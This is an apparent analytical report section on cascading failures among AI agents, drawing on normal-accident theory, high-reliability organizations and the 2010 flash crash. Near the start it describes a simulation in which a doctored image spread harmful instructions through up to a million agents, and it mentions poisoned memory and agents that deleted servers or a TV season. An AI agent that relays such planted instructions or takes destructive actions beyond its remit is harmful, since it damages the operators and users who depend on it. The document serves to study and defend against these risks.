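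In a small experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then answered factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per rewrite. The experiment shows how small losses add up, but it is poor evidence of how fast current agents lose information, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and some prompts asked for styles, such as humor, that invite changes.

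Hammond and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to reach them all grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubles at every step, for example, it grows from one to a million in about 20 steps and to a billion in about 30. But an attacker had designed this image to spread. Ordinary mistakes spread less easily, as Xie and colleagues found when they planted plain false claims in agents' messages.

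Agents that adapt to one another can also go around in cycles or change their behavior abruptly after a small disturbance. In mathematical models of agents that learn from each other, chaos (tiny differences at the start leading to completely different outcomes) can become the norm as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues know of no such chaos in leading AI systems, and most of the research uses small, abstract games. Language models usually don't retrain while they work, so these results may not apply to them. But agents can get into cycles without learning, as the shop's two agents did when they kept deleting and relaunching servers, each following a fixed goal.

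The argument about concentration is better supported. Because few companies can afford to build leading models, many agents share the same weaknesses, and one developer's update can affect them all. Bad updates at Anthropic and OpenAI have already affected many agents at once, though on a modest scale.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, included cascading failures in its December 2025 list for agents. The entry describes a single fault that "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm" (quoted in Fainstein, *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*). The fault might be a false statement a model made up, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. A working draft of the entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, contrasts agents with earlier applications whose output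 went to a person for review.

Adversa AI, a security company, adds that agents form new connections while they run and act faster than people can respond. It also says errors in traditional software typically stay local, which is hard to reconcile with the outages at AWS, Google and Cloudflare. Cascades are an old problem in software, and agents mainly reduce the number of people in a position to stop them. The OWASP definition sets no scale for "system-wide harm", which could mean harm to one company's ordering system or to a country's payments. Reid and colleagues leave severity out of their analysis because it depends on what an organization uses its agents for.

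### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He classified systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. A system is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Complexity produces combinations of small faults that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets them develop before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

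His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Perrow did not think more safeguards would solve the problem, because each one adds complexity. Hochstein made a similar point about the five safeguards that combined to remove DynamoDB's address. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs central control and rehearsed procedures.

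Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organizations that seemed to manage both, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability organizations, as researchers call them, had far fewer serious accidents than their dangers would suggest. Their staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes. Who had authority also depended on the situation. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing.

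The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents, some of which the military had failed to learn from, and judged that the evidence favored Perrow. Defenders of the other theory can answer that no weapon went off by accident. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents happen, so a long safe period is compatible with both theories.

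Agents that choose their tools as they go are complex in Perrow's sense, but their owners can decide how tightly to couple them. If the online shop's agent changes prices directly, a mistake reaches customers at once, but if the changes take effect the next morning, the manager has a night to find it. The high-reliability practices are harder to transfer. Carrier crews rehearse with equipment they know well, whereas a provider can change an agent's model within days. Meta and Cloudflare run drills for their engineers, but a small shop may have nobody to train.

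### Slow adoption and resilience

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes a more recent case against expecting catastrophe. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast it transforms society. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption is especially slow where mistakes endanger people. If they are right, agents will gain control of important systems gradually, and the early failures will be small enough to learn from.

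Kapoor and colleagues also want society to rely on many defenses, with resilience at the center. Resilience is the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it. Its advantage is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. A backup that an agent cannot delete protects a shop equally well against a faulty script or a tired engineer's mistake.

This case has gaps. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component today", so they are recommending an investment that society has mostly not made. Hammond and colleagues expect competition to favor agents that act without waiting for people, which would speed up adoption. An agent can also gain power over an important system without anyone formally deciding to grant it, for example by inheriting an engineer's permissions. Slow adoption on average is also little protection if the early adopters include companies that everyone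 else depends on, and AWS was already letting agents work on its own systems in 2025.

Operators tighten controls after failures, as AWS did when it made peer review mandatory for production access. Other companies can learn from a failure only if it is disclosed, and the Cost Explorer interruption nearly stayed secret.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices suddenly fell 5–6% that afternoon and recovered almost as quickly. Estimates of the temporary loss in value range from hundreds of billions of dollars, in Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016), to about $1 trillion, in Hammond and colleagues' report. Two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), produced the official account. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of it.

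The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The European debt crisis had unsettled traders, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk by 55% since early morning. At 2:32 PM Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this sale took 20 minutes.

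High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold many for long, so they soon began selling too. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

Whether such a loop keeps growing depends on how many times each contract is traded. Suppose every contract the program sells changes hands m times within the next minute. The program's sales then add 0.09 × m times the previous minute's volume to the new volume. If m is 5, they add 45% and the loop dies down. If m is above about 11 (1 / 0.09), volume grows every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. Like a server in a retry storm, the program responded to a measure of activity that no longer reflected real demand.

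By 2:45, trading was heavy even though waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard protects against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. The safeguard acts when such a chain would move the price more than six index points, about 0.6% at the time. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Prices steadied and soon rose, although the fund's program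 kept selling until about 2:51.

The pause did not protect individual shares. Many firms' trading programs had stopped automatically after the sudden fall so that staff could assess the risk. Each stop was prudent, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Trades went through at one cent or $100,000 because the only remaining offers were placeholders that traders had never meant to use. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, but let less extreme trades stand.

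A circuit breaker on every agent could have the same weakness. Each breaker protects the agent's owner, but if many companies' agents supply a service together and all stop at the same sign of trouble, the service stops too. The exchange's pause worked differently because it stopped all E-mini traders at once and let them return together.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators concluded that the fund's program set off the crash in a market already under stress. They had been less sure in their preliminary report, where they allowed that the fall in futures might have been a result of the turmoil, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

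*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports that Nanex, a market data company, found that most of the fund's sales came after prices had hit bottom. This is consistent with the official figures, which show that the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The program may still have contributed to the fall, since it accounted for a large share of the selling in those 13 minutes, when investors other than short-term traders sold a net total of just over 80,000 contracts.

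Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to study the high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash. They found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three days before. The combined net holdings of all the short-term traders in the study never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. The most active programs were therefore behaving normally while the market failed. This is probably the most worrying finding about the crash for anyone who tests agents one at a time, because a test of each program might have found nothing wrong.

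In 2015 the US government blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader, for contributing to the crash with large sell orders he did not intend to carry out. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash, because they were far from the current price and such orders had little or no effect on later prices. The researchers find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data but cannot rule out every alternative, because they had no access to the trading programs.

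Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterward. The pause had happened shortly before, so the label, the pause or both could have brought buyers back. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not consider data delays the primary cause.

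CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010, the month after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a stock for five minutes across all US markets if its price moves 10% within five minutes. According to MarketWatch, the rule at first covered only stocks in the S&P 500, and in September the SEC extended it to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some funds. But in October 2014, US government bonds had a "flash rally", and an article published by LSE cites this as a reason to stop treating the 2010 crash as an isolated event.

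Agents would be harder to pause than E-mini traders. All E-mini trades passed through one exchange, which could stop them and reopen the market in an orderly way, whereas agents act through thousands of separate services. A model provider could pause calls to its own models, but not to its competitors'. The pause would also have to be longer, since five seconds makes little difference to an agent that takes ten seconds per step.

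### What decides how bad it gets

Suppose 10,000 online shops each have an agent that can issue refunds, and half of these agents use the same model. A faulty update makes each of those 5,000 agents issue one wrong $50 refund a minute, and the provider takes three hours to reverse the update. The shops pay out 900,000 wrong refunds, worth $45 million. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

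| Change | Wrong refunds not recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900,000 | $45 million |
| Only a tenth of the shops use the model | 180,000 | $9 million |
| The provider reverses the update in 30 minutes | 150,000 | $7.5 million |
| No agent can issue more than 20 refunds a day | 100,000 | $5 million |
| Shops hold refunds for a day and cancel 99% of the wrong ones | 9,000 | $450,000 |

With all four changes, 200 wrong refunds remain, totaling $10,000. Severe damage therefore requires several things to go wrong at once. That is reassuring only if the protections fail independently. If the shops used the same faulty model to check the held refunds, for example, it might approve them all.

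When agents stop working, the damage depends largely on whether people can take over. A shop whose agents answer 1,000 messages a day will manage if its staff can answer 800. If it has cut so many staff that those left can answer only 50, its customer service effectively closes until the agents are working again.

There is too little public data on deployment to tell how close the world is to such conditions. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as "still relatively rare", though some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders. They gave no count, and their description is almost two years old. More recent counts, such as Hou and colleagues' scan of agent projects and Laurenzo's audit of tool calls, measure activity but not how many agents can change an important system. A useful count would give, for each model,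 the number of agents that can do so and what they can change. Model providers can count calls, but their customers decide the permissions, so neither group has all the information needed.

### From a long outage to irreversible harm

Most of the damage from an outage stops growing once the service returns, although an outage can be very expensive and a delay in a hospital can lead to deaths. Irreversible harm remains even after every system has recovered. The Swedish television season that an agent reportedly deleted would be a small example if no other copy exists.

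More has to go wrong for a failure among agents to cause large-scale, irreversible harm than to cause a long outage. The agents must be able to do something that nobody can undo, such as damaging equipment, publishing secrets or harming people. They must do it in many places, or in one place that many people depend on. Protections that don't rely on a model, such as spending limits, offline backups and mechanical safety valves, must be missing or fail. The harm must also be complete before people can stop it. A retry storm among shopping agents meets none of these conditions by itself, however long it lasts.

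A power outage could connect the two kinds of failure, because a long enough outage can exhaust the backup power that other services need. This would not require the agents to take any destructive action, but operators would have to be unable to run the grid by hand, and repairs would have to take longer than the backup power lasted.

Military systems could meet the conditions faster. Hammond and colleagues warn about agents committed in advance to carrying out a threat, using the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system. Such a commitment is meant to make backing down difficult, so it removes the chance for a person to question the alarm. Two rival countries also have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides, and nobody can undo a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled trades in 2010.
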